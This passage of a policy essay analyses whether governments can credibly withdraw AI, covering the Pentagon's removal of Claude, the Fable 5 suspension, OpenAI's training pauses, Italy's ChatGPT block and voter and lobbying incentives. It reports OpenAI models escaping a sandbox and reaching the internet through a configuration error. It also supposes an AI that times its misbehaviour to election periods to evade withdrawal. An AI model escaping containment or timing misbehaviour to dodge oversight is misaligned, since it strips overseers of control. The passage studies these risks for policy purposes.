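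Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, though accounts differ on the date. He had announced on 27 February that he was ordering the designation. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon told the public on 5 March. The California court and the federal appeals court in Washington both use 3 March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's order.

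### What each side argued

The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful capability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

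Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with what AI makes possible. It said it could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to installed models.

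The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing. She also found that the law Hegseth had relied on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, did not cover Anthropic. But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a second designation that Hegseth had made under a broader law from 2018. It held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product.

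The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court accepted that the law in the California case requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but could not forbid its contractors from dealing with Anthropic elsewhere. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November.

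### Seven months instead of six

Most civilian agencies obeyed within days. The office that manages federal staff blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Civilian agencies had presumably built less around Claude than the military had.

The Pentagon moved its deadline twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. In a memo dated 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a deadline of 180 days, ending on 2 September. On 2 April she restarted the 180 days with a nearly identical memo, which moved the deadline to 29 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports. She no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk" in the new memo, probably because Lin had temporarily blocked the California designation a week earlier.

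Each layer of command also took time to pass the order down. The Air Force issued its own version only on 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July. The contractors then had to find out where they used Claude, which was difficult because a firm that buys software through a chain of suppliers may not know which AI model the software uses.

Many of the people who had to carry out the order didn't want to. Staff and contractors told Air Force Times they considered Claude better than the alternatives, and one said xAI's model Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others considered removing Claude in a way that would let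 them bring it back quickly.

Those bets made the order harder to enforce, much as people in Kydland and Prescott's example make it harder for the government to refuse to build dams when they build houses on a flood plain. The officials had some grounds for expecting the government to relent. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The lawsuits gave the officials another reason to wait, since a judge might undo the order after they had done the work.

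Estimates of the disruption are mostly anecdotal. Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven and rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, who runs a military contractor, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. In March the Pentagon's chief digital officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving the Iran operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Trade associations told the California court that their members faced cancelled contracts and would have to re-engineer products sold to the government.

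By 10 September, however, about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, Michael told reporters (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Saunders's estimate turned out to be too high, at least for the department as a whole. People who will bear the burden of removing an AI system have good reason to expect the worst, and a government deciding whether to carry out a threat will hear mostly from them.

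On Monday 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after Hegseth's original deadline. Several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Michael had said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". These accounts are hard to reconcile. Michael had an interest in making the move look easy, and the BBC's sources included contractors and former officials who knew only parts of the department.

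The Pentagon may have continued to use Claude after the October announcement. When asked in a television interview on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said it did not do so for "war activities" or supply chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He did not rule out other uses, but a remark on live television is weak evidence that they continued.

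### Other AI took Claude's place

Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms for classified systems with xAI, Google and six other technology companies. The Pentagon therefore replaced Claude with other suppliers' models, and analysts who had used Claude to summarise intelligence switched to those.

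There were small exceptions where AI labor was actually withdrawn. An official told Air Force Times that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This appears to have been a stopgap, and the official described the whole change as wasteful.

While the Pentagon was dropping Claude, it was also coming to depend more on AI. One official told Vincent that staff must put each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and should have several. That would make the next change of supplier easier. Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor, told O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, that it expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because it did not rely on a single model.

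But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. If all such models were dangerous, the Pentagon would have added to the danger by replacing Claude with several others.

The seven months are good evidence that the Pentagon badly wanted to avoid a period without AI. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple, so switching Claude off would have been quick. It took longer to reconnect everything that staff had built around Claude, get security approval for its successors and learn what mistakes the new models make. A department willing to go without AI in the meantime could have skipped most of this work. Bureaucracy and lawsuits also caused some of the delay, so the seven months don't precisely measure the Pentagon's dependence.

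The exemptions also indicate that the Pentagon planned to replace Claude with other models rather than go without AI. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Davies was prepared to consider keeping Claude past the deadline for critical work that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". The order applied where another model could do the job, but the Pentagon might let Claude stay where removing it would have left the job to people or left it undone.

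Hegseth carried out his threat during a war and against the wishes of many users, so the threat to replace Anthropic was credible. It still failed to make Anthropic give up its restrictions, partly because the company had little to lose from the contract itself. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, at most 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $14 billion a year in February. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars more in 2026 if other customers with military business also left. But in the week after the order, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, according to O'Brien and Toropin. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the restrictions would contradict its founding purpose, so it might have refused even if it had expected to lose much more.

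The case also differs from that of the grid operator's misbehaving AI because the Pentagon had no complaint about how well Claude worked. It was trying to make a supplier remove restrictions that the supplier considered a safety measure. A government facing a dangerous AI would have a stronger reason to act quickly, but it would still have to rebuild its systems and deal with reluctant users.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

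On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The government feared that attackers could get round Fable's safeguards and use the model to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's view, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

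The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. In late June the government let it supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether, and by 1 July Fable was available worldwide again.

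Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and its competitors' models stayed available throughout. A business that had built Fable into its software could send its requests to another model, although Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check first whether their contracts and internal rules allowed it. Customers therefore lost some quality and time but still had AI labor. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it.

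The availability of other models helps explain why Anthropic could shut Fable down so quickly, but not why the suspension was short. If anything, good substitutes should make a ban easier to keep in place, because customers have less reason to demand the product back. The bargain that Anthropic and the government reached better explains the short suspension. Anthropic promised to give the government its most advanced models for testing before release, to assign research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious each method of bypassing the safeguards is.

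Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It had just filed to go public, and investors would worry about a company whose best product the government could turn off at any time (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department had taken away the whole market for Anthropic's newest models, while the Pentagon could take away only one customer. The department restored that market once Anthropic cooperated, which fits Schelling's point that some threats work only when a promise comes with them.

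The June order is thus the better evidence of the two that threatening an AI company's sales can change its conduct. It provides very little evidence about whether a government could do without AI, because nobody had to. A harder test would have been an order against every model of similar ability from every company, after businesses had spent a year building on them.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was deliberately slowing down. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was also on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it. OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally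 grow as the models become more capable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It used the time to make its research environments more secure and expand monitoring of them. The large run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and said it would also pause evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). Inference means running a trained model, and tool use lets the model act, for instance by running code. So the pause affected work that AI was doing inside the company.

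Of the year's company pauses, this one came closest to a withdrawal of AI labor. Some of OpenAI's researchers presumably had to postpone work they would have given to the newest models, or do it by hand. But the restriction covered only the most capable systems, and the company kept using AI labor even for the repairs. To test its new defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that nobody had known about.

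OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident. It disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did would therefore have had no public confirmation for three weeks that the pause was over. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

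OpenAI's rival Anthropic said at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Another rival, Google, announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Companies train models well before announcing them, so Google would probably have launched at about the same time without OpenAI's pause, and the timing doesn't show that Google profited from it.

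OpenAI probably lost little ground to competitors. Its customers kept their existing models, and on 3 September, between the two pauses, it began releasing a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. A two-week pause delays later models by about two weeks, which a company can hope to make up. The pauses show that a leading company will stop training without an agreement when its own models have just embarrassed it and it expects to restart soon, but not that it would accept a year-long pause while others continued.

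### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

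Anthropic's old pledge required it to accept a competitive loss, however large, while its new policy keeps open the option of pausing when the loss would be small. In Anthropic's defence, nobody could be sure it would have kept the old pledge if a pause had threatened its survival. If it would have broken the pledge, then dropping it only revealed that the pledge was not credible.

But the exception applies when a promise is most needed, in a close race. Suppose three companies are about level and each adopts the same rule. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three believe their safeguards are inadequate. Each may still be willing to stop if the others do, as in an assurance game, but the rule gives none of them a reason to expect that the others will. Amodei tried to address this problem in September by proposing that the industry slow down together.

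### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority had tried something closer to withdrawal three years earlier. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, objecting that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

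To study what happens when workers suddenly lose an AI tool, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries during the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) covers the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, as did use of one such tool, Tor, which hides where a user is connecting from.

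The economists' later work does not support using the 50 per cent figure as a measure of the harm from losing AI. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users and measured the quality of the code as well as its quantity. After the block, less experienced programmers in Italy showed a short-term rise in both, while experienced programmers became less productive on more routine tasks. The effect thus depended on the programmer's experience and the task, and the tool may have been hindering some people.

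Neither version measures a complete withdrawal. The order applied only to ChatGPT, so programmers could still use other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot. Some also evaded the block. ChatGPT was only four months old, and nobody had replaced a workforce with it or redesigned a power grid around it. The regulator could therefore block it without much risk, and got OpenAI to make changes within a month.

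OpenAI obeyed the Italian order, but its users did not have to, and blocking a website doesn't stop people who can appear to be in another country. This evasion matters more for later cases, because a government that promises its neighbours to withdraw AI from an industry would have to control what thousands of workers do as well as what suppliers sell. The Pentagon had that kind of authority over its staff, and some of them still delayed for months.

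### How the cases compare

Only two of the cases involved any withdrawal worth the name, and in both it was partial and brief.

| Case | Who decided | How long it took or lasted | What did the work meanwhile | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The US president and defence secretary | About seven months to remove | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with some work by hand | Supplier substitution |
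| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US Commerce Department, with Anthropic cutting off all customers | 18 days | Anthropic's other models and those of competitors | Supplier substitution |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Existing models | Development pause |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Less than two weeks, until 1 October | Existing models, with some tool-using work inside the company on hold | Development pause, with a partial withdrawal inside the company |
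| Anthropic's pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic | No pause took place | Nothing stopped | Weaker promise of a development pause |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data-protection authority | Four weeks | Other AI tools, people working unaided, and ChatGPT itself for those who evaded the block | Partial withdrawal |

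## When voters bear the cost of withdrawal

No government in the cases from 2023 to 2026 took away AI labor that most of its voters relied on. If one had removed AI from the power grid, households would have noticed higher bills or rationed power within weeks. An official who needs their votes has to consider their reaction as well as the danger from the AI.

### Losses that voters see

Suppose the AI that dispatches power on the grid has misbehaved, and the energy minister orders its removal. Human dispatchers burn more fuel to keep the grid stable, so bills go up, and factories lose power at the busiest hours. Voters know the minister gave the order, but they can't see the blackout it prevented.

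In the single decision-maker example, a misbehaving AI left in place had a 28 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If 100 ministers each removed such an AI, 72 of them would have had no disaster even if they had left it in place. Critics who said the minister had raised bills for nothing would be right in those 72 cases, but nobody could tell which cases they were. A year without a disaster after the withdrawal therefore gives voters almost no evidence about whether it was a good decision.

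Timing makes this worse. Suppose the 28 per cent risk is spread over four years, while the 10 units of loss from withdrawal come in the first few weeks. If an election is three months away, the chance of a disaster before it is only about 2 per cent. A minister who cares only about what voters will have seen by election day weighs a certain loss of 10 units against an expected loss of 2, and leaves the AI in place. If the election is four years away, the expected loss is the full 28, and the same minister withdraws the AI. The minister starts to favour withdrawal when the election is more than about 15 months away.

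Most officials also care about the public good. A minister who gives equal weight to the whole danger (28) and to the part that voters would see within three months (2) counts leaving the AI in place as a loss of 15, and withdraws it only if withdrawal would cause a smaller loss. A decision-maker with no election to face would accept any loss below 28.

An AI or a developer that foresees this will take the threat least seriously just before an election. If a minister looks no further than the next election, the threat is empty for the last 15 months of a four-year term, about a third of the time. With elections every two years, as in the US House of Representatives, it would be empty almost two-thirds of the time. A strategically capable AI could wait until those months to misbehave, and a developer could delay admitting a fault until then.

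These sums assume that voters blame a minister as much for a disaster as for an equally large rise in costs. If they blame the minister only half as much for the disaster, the election has to be nearly 33 months away before withdrawal is worthwhile.

### Disaster relief and disaster prevention

Officials seem to get little credit for disasters they prevent. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in about 3,100 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election year, so their results are based on changes within each county.

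Voters rewarded disaster relief. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government spent accordingly, averaging about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

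Whether spending won votes depended on who received the money. Payments to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared protection, which a withdrawal of AI would also provide. The data don't support the more obvious explanation, that voters have short memories, because spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over three years. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, when there was no doubt about who deserved the credit.

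The study is only a partial test of the mechanism, because it looks at preventive measures that voters ignore, and a minister who withdraws AI has to worry about one that voters would punish. A levee costs each taxpayer very little, but running the grid without AI could cost each household a noticeable sum every month, which would give people a reason to object.

The public may also have witnessed the misbehaviour that leads to a withdrawal, so preparedness after a famous disaster may be the better comparison. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. In Los Angeles County, 67 per cent voted in favour, even though most of the spending would not directly benefit the county. Visible danger can therefore make prevention popular with voters, at least for a while.

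Concern about hurricane protection soon faded in New Orleans itself. Late in 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The comparison exaggerates the drop because the survey questions differed, but a government that wants to withdraw AI after a frightening incident probably has months rather than years before voters lose patience. The Pentagon needed seven months just to replace Claude with other models.

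### Wind turbines in Ontario

Punishment is the other half of the mechanism, and Stokes (2015) measured it in Ontario, Canada, in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*. In 2009 the province's Liberal government passed a law that encouraged companies to build wind turbines and removed local communities' power to refuse them. Companies built where the wind was strong and landowners were willing. Because communities did not choose whether to get turbines, places with and without them could be compared fairly.

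Stokes used election results from 2003, 2007 and 2011 for 6,186 precincts. By 2011, 184 of them had a proposed or working turbine, including 52 where one was running. The Liberals' share of the vote fell by 4 to 5 percentage points more in precincts with a proposed turbine than in similar precincts without one, and by about 10 points more where a turbine was running. The effect extended about 3 kilometres from the turbine site. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where companies would propose turbines, and found a fall of about 8 points within that distance.

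Most of these voters knew which party was responsible. Ontario's Liberals had passed the law, and the federal Liberal Party, which had no part in it, lost only 1 or 2 points within 3 kilometres of a turbine. A minister who orders a withdrawal can't count on voters blaming someone else.

In a 2010 poll, 90 per cent of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region. Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost about 6,050 votes over turbines in the 2011 election, possibly too few to decide a single seat. But the party fell one seat short of a majority, newspapers blamed the turbines, and in 2012 the government froze its wind energy policy. Stokes thinks the local backlash was the likely reason for the freeze. If so, a few thousand angry voters had more influence than a large and mostly silent majority, partly because politicians overestimated the damage the backlash had done.

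An AI company could exploit the same mistake to defeat a threat of withdrawal, since it would only need to convince ministers that voters will punish them.

Withdrawal would most resemble the Ontario case if the losses fell on one place, such as a town whose main factory can't run without the steady power that AI provides. If withdrawal instead raised bills for everybody on the grid, far more households would be affected, but each would lose less than the neighbours of a turbine believed they had lost. A turbine also stays in view for decades, whereas the worst disruption from a withdrawal might be over before the next election. Stokes's figures are therefore good evidence that voters punish losses imposed on them for the general good, but a poor guide to how many votes a withdrawal would lose.

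### The TikTok law

The United States has already passed a law that could take a popular service away from its own voters. TikTok, a video app, had about 170 million American users in 2024, by the company's count. Members of Congress feared that its Chinese owner, ByteDance, would give users' data to China's government or let it influence what Americans saw. A law signed in April 2024 gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies that kept the app running would face fines of up to $5,000 per user.

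Fear of voters didn't stop the law from passing. The House approved the first version 352 to 65 in March 2024, an election year, even though TikTok had urged its users to call their representatives. The Senate passed the final version 79 to 18 as part of a foreign aid package. But Congress did put off the loss until after the election. The first version gave ByteDance about six months to sell TikTok, which would have run out roughly two weeks before the election, and the final version gave it nine. Supporters of the change said a buyer would need the extra time, which is reasonable, so the dates alone don't show that they were worried about voters.

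The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok cut off its American users late the next evening, then restored the service about half a day later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he kept extending the delay for a year. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that moved the American app into a joint venture. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent, and Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX took 15 per cent each.

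Voters explain only part of this. In Pew Research Center surveys, support for a ban fell from 50 per cent of American adults in March 2023 to 32 per cent in the summer of 2024, as losing the app became more likely. Even then, only 28 per cent opposed a ban. Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok himself in 2020, credited the app with helping him win young voters. But the non-enforcement began after he had won the last election he was allowed to contest, so fear of losing one was probably not his main motive. He was also bargaining with China over trade, and one of his party's largest donors had a stake in ByteDance.

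The threat had some effect, since the law eventually got ByteDance to give up most of the business. But a threat to remove AI from a critical function would face much more pressure than this one did. TikTok is entertainment, and its users could have switched to similar apps the same day. Even so, the shutdown lasted only half a day, and the president then set aside a law that large majorities in both parties had voted for.

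### What American voters said about AI in 2026

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 seem to be evidence against this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their communities.

Several candidates campaigned on this unease and won. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both used it to unseat Republicans, despite heavy spending by the industry's donors. Both states are major sites of data center construction. A Republican lobbyist told them that her party's promise to "beat China" had not persuaded voters where it needed to. If she is right, the accusation of falling behind a rival might do less political damage to a government that withdrew AI than the higher bills would. But this is one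 lobbyist's opinion after a defeat, and nobody had asked those voters to give up anything.

Other polls found similar unease. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) surveyed 1,330 people in February and March on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five per cent said too little, including 53 per cent of Republicans, and 8 per cent said too much. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 76 per cent said their top priority for AI was safety and 12 per cent said innovation.

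Neither question includes a price. Someone can choose safety over innovation without expecting to pay for it, just as Ontarians could support wind power without living near a turbine. It would be more useful to ask whether people would accept an extra $20 a month on their electricity bill for a year to remove AI from the grid, and to vary the amount between groups of respondents. The answers would show how quickly support falls as the price rises, which a minister deciding on a withdrawal needs to know.

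People who oppose a nearby data center are also objecting to visible local burdens. They expect noise, construction and higher power bills, while the benefits go to users everywhere. So the mechanism Stokes described currently works against AI. A withdrawal would reverse this, because voters would see the loss of AI labor on their bills but would not see the benefit of withdrawing it.

*How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that inflation, a visible cost, did much of the damage to Republicans. In a survey of voters in all 50 states, about two-thirds said that Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about 8 in 10 of these voted for the Democratic candidate for the House. In Texas, about 2 in 10 voters said that inflation had caused them severe hardship, and some three-quarters of this group backed the Democrat for the Senate.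 Voters blamed inflation on Trump's tariffs and his war in Iran, so calling a policy a matter of national security doesn't protect a president from blame for its effect on prices. Many of these voters may also have opposed the war for other reasons.

This also makes it hard to say how much AI mattered. Edwards-Levy (2026) reports in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* that the winning coalition was united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, cites a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. *Trump and AI*, a poll taken that same week, found that only 19 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, and 29 per cent weren't sure. Many voters have opinions about AI but have not yet tied them firmly to a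 party.

Meanwhile, more people would have something to lose. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. In August 2025 nearly 10 per cent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from under 4 per cent two years earlier. Both figures are more than a year old and surely too low. They also leave out people who depend on AI without knowing it, such as the customers of a utility that uses it. These people can sincerely tell a pollster that they want less AI, then discover only after it is withdrawn that they relied on it.

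### When voters punish an empty threat

Voters can also make a threat more credible. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon modeled a crisis in which two states can each attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down suffers an audience cost, which is punishment by voters or other domestic audiences for not carrying out the threat. This cost grows as the crisis goes on, until a leader may lose more by retreating than by fighting. An opponent who can see this has a reason to give way first. Fearon concluded that the side facing the larger audience costs is less likely to back down, and that democracies may therefore signal their intentions more credibly than other states.

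Applied to withdrawal, Fearon's audience cost works against the punishment for higher bills. Let *D* be the danger that withdrawal would remove, *K* the loss it would cause, *V* the punishment an official expects from voters for withdrawing, and *A* the punishment for having threatened withdrawal and backed down. If the official counts all four equally, the threat is credible when

*D* + *A* > *K* + *V*.

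With a danger of 28 and a loss of 40, and no punishment from voters for withdrawing, the threat is credible only if the penalty for backing down is more than 12. If the official also expects voters to impose a punishment of 5 for the higher bills, the penalty must be more than 17. When the loss is only 10, the threat is credible even with no penalty for backing down, as long as the punishment for withdrawing is below 18.

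There is some evidence that audience costs exist. Michael Tomz tested for them in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by describing a foreign invasion to a sample of Americans. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to send troops and then didn't. The outcome was the same in both versions, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat.

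Real leaders can often avoid this. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of, and that the public cares more about whether a policy was wise than whether it matched an earlier statement. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that a president who justifies a retreat by citing new information loses much less approval.

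An AI developer can easily supply new information. Suppose the minister has promised to remove the dispatch AI on 1 March, and in late February the developer releases a new version and says it has fixed the fault. The minister can then keep the AI and claim that the threat worked, which may be true. But few voters could tell a real repair from a superficial one, so most wouldn't know whether to punish the minister.

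Audience costs also depend on voters noticing that a leader has backed down and objecting to it. The Pentagon twice moved its deadline for removing Claude, and Trump put off enforcing the TikTok law for a year. Neither delay became a major issue in the midterms. Most people had probably never heard of the Pentagon's deadline, and many of those who followed the TikTok story most closely were users who wanted the app to stay.

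### Which effect is stronger

Electoral punishment for withdrawal should be the stronger effect when many voters would soon lose something and the misbehaviour is hard to explain. For example, if a bank goes back to manual processing because of unexplained errors in its payment software, millions of customers wait days for their wages, and hardly any of them will read the technical report that prompted the change. A government that had privately warned the bank's supplier could drop the matter without the public noticing.

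Audience costs are more likely to make a threat credible when the threat is public and specific, and when voters have already suffered from the misbehaviour. Suppose the dispatch AI blacks out a city in winter, and the prime minister says on television that if it happens again, people will be running the grid within 30 days. If it does happen again, the opposition will replay that speech every day. Voters will also have been through two blackouts, so some of them will accept higher bills to avoid a third. An official who wants the threat believed should therefore name the trigger and the date, and ask independent engineers to judge whether the fault has been repaired. That makes it harder to find an excuse to back down, but it also means the official may have to carry out a withdrawal that has become a mistake.

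As reliance on AI grows, withdrawal does more harm to more voters, while the embarrassment of a broken promise stays about the same, so the balance shifts toward backing down. Voters may even come to welcome the broken promise. In Tomz's experiment, people disapproved of a president who backed down even though he kept the country out of a war, but he hadn't threatened to take away a service they relied on.

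## Lobbying by companies, users and other beneficiaries

If a government removed AI from the power grid, most households would notice only a higher bill, but the company that sells the dispatch software could lose its main product, and a factory that depends on very steady power might have to close. A beneficiary is anyone who would lose from the withdrawal of AI. The term covers developers and their investors, businesses that have built on AI, and people who prefer working with it, such as the military staff who were slow to give up Claude.

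### Why a few companies can outdo millions of households

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, and that large groups fail more often than small ones. Suppose withdrawal would cost three AI companies $200 million each but leave ten million households $160 better off each, because a safer grid is worth more to them than the rise in their bills. The households would gain $1.6 billion in total, far more than the $600 million the companies would lose.

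A $20 donation from one household hardly changes the chance that a campaign for withdrawal succeeds, though, and if it does succeed, the household gets the safer grid whether or not it gave. Most households will therefore leave the campaign to others. Many won't find out what is at stake, since learning about grid software takes time and one informed voter is very unlikely to change the outcome.

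Each of the three companies is also tempted to leave the lobbying to the others, but each can see whether the others have paid, and each has $200 million to lose. Olson pointed out that in a small group, one member may gain enough from the effort to make paying for all of it worthwhile.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they attract members with benefits that outsiders can't get, such as legal advice or insurance, and lobby as a by-product. Many businesses that use AI already belong to trade associations of this kind, like those that told the California court how losing Claude would affect their members. The people whom a withdrawal would spare from a blackout have no such association, and nobody can identify them.

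### What it takes to change a government's mind

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman built the standard economic model of such lobbying in *Protection for Sale* (1994), which was about tariffs. In its simplest form, a government chooses the policy that gives it the highest value of

*G* = *C* + *aW*,

where *C* is the contributions it receives from lobbies, *W* is public welfare, and *a* is the weight it puts on public welfare compared with contributions.

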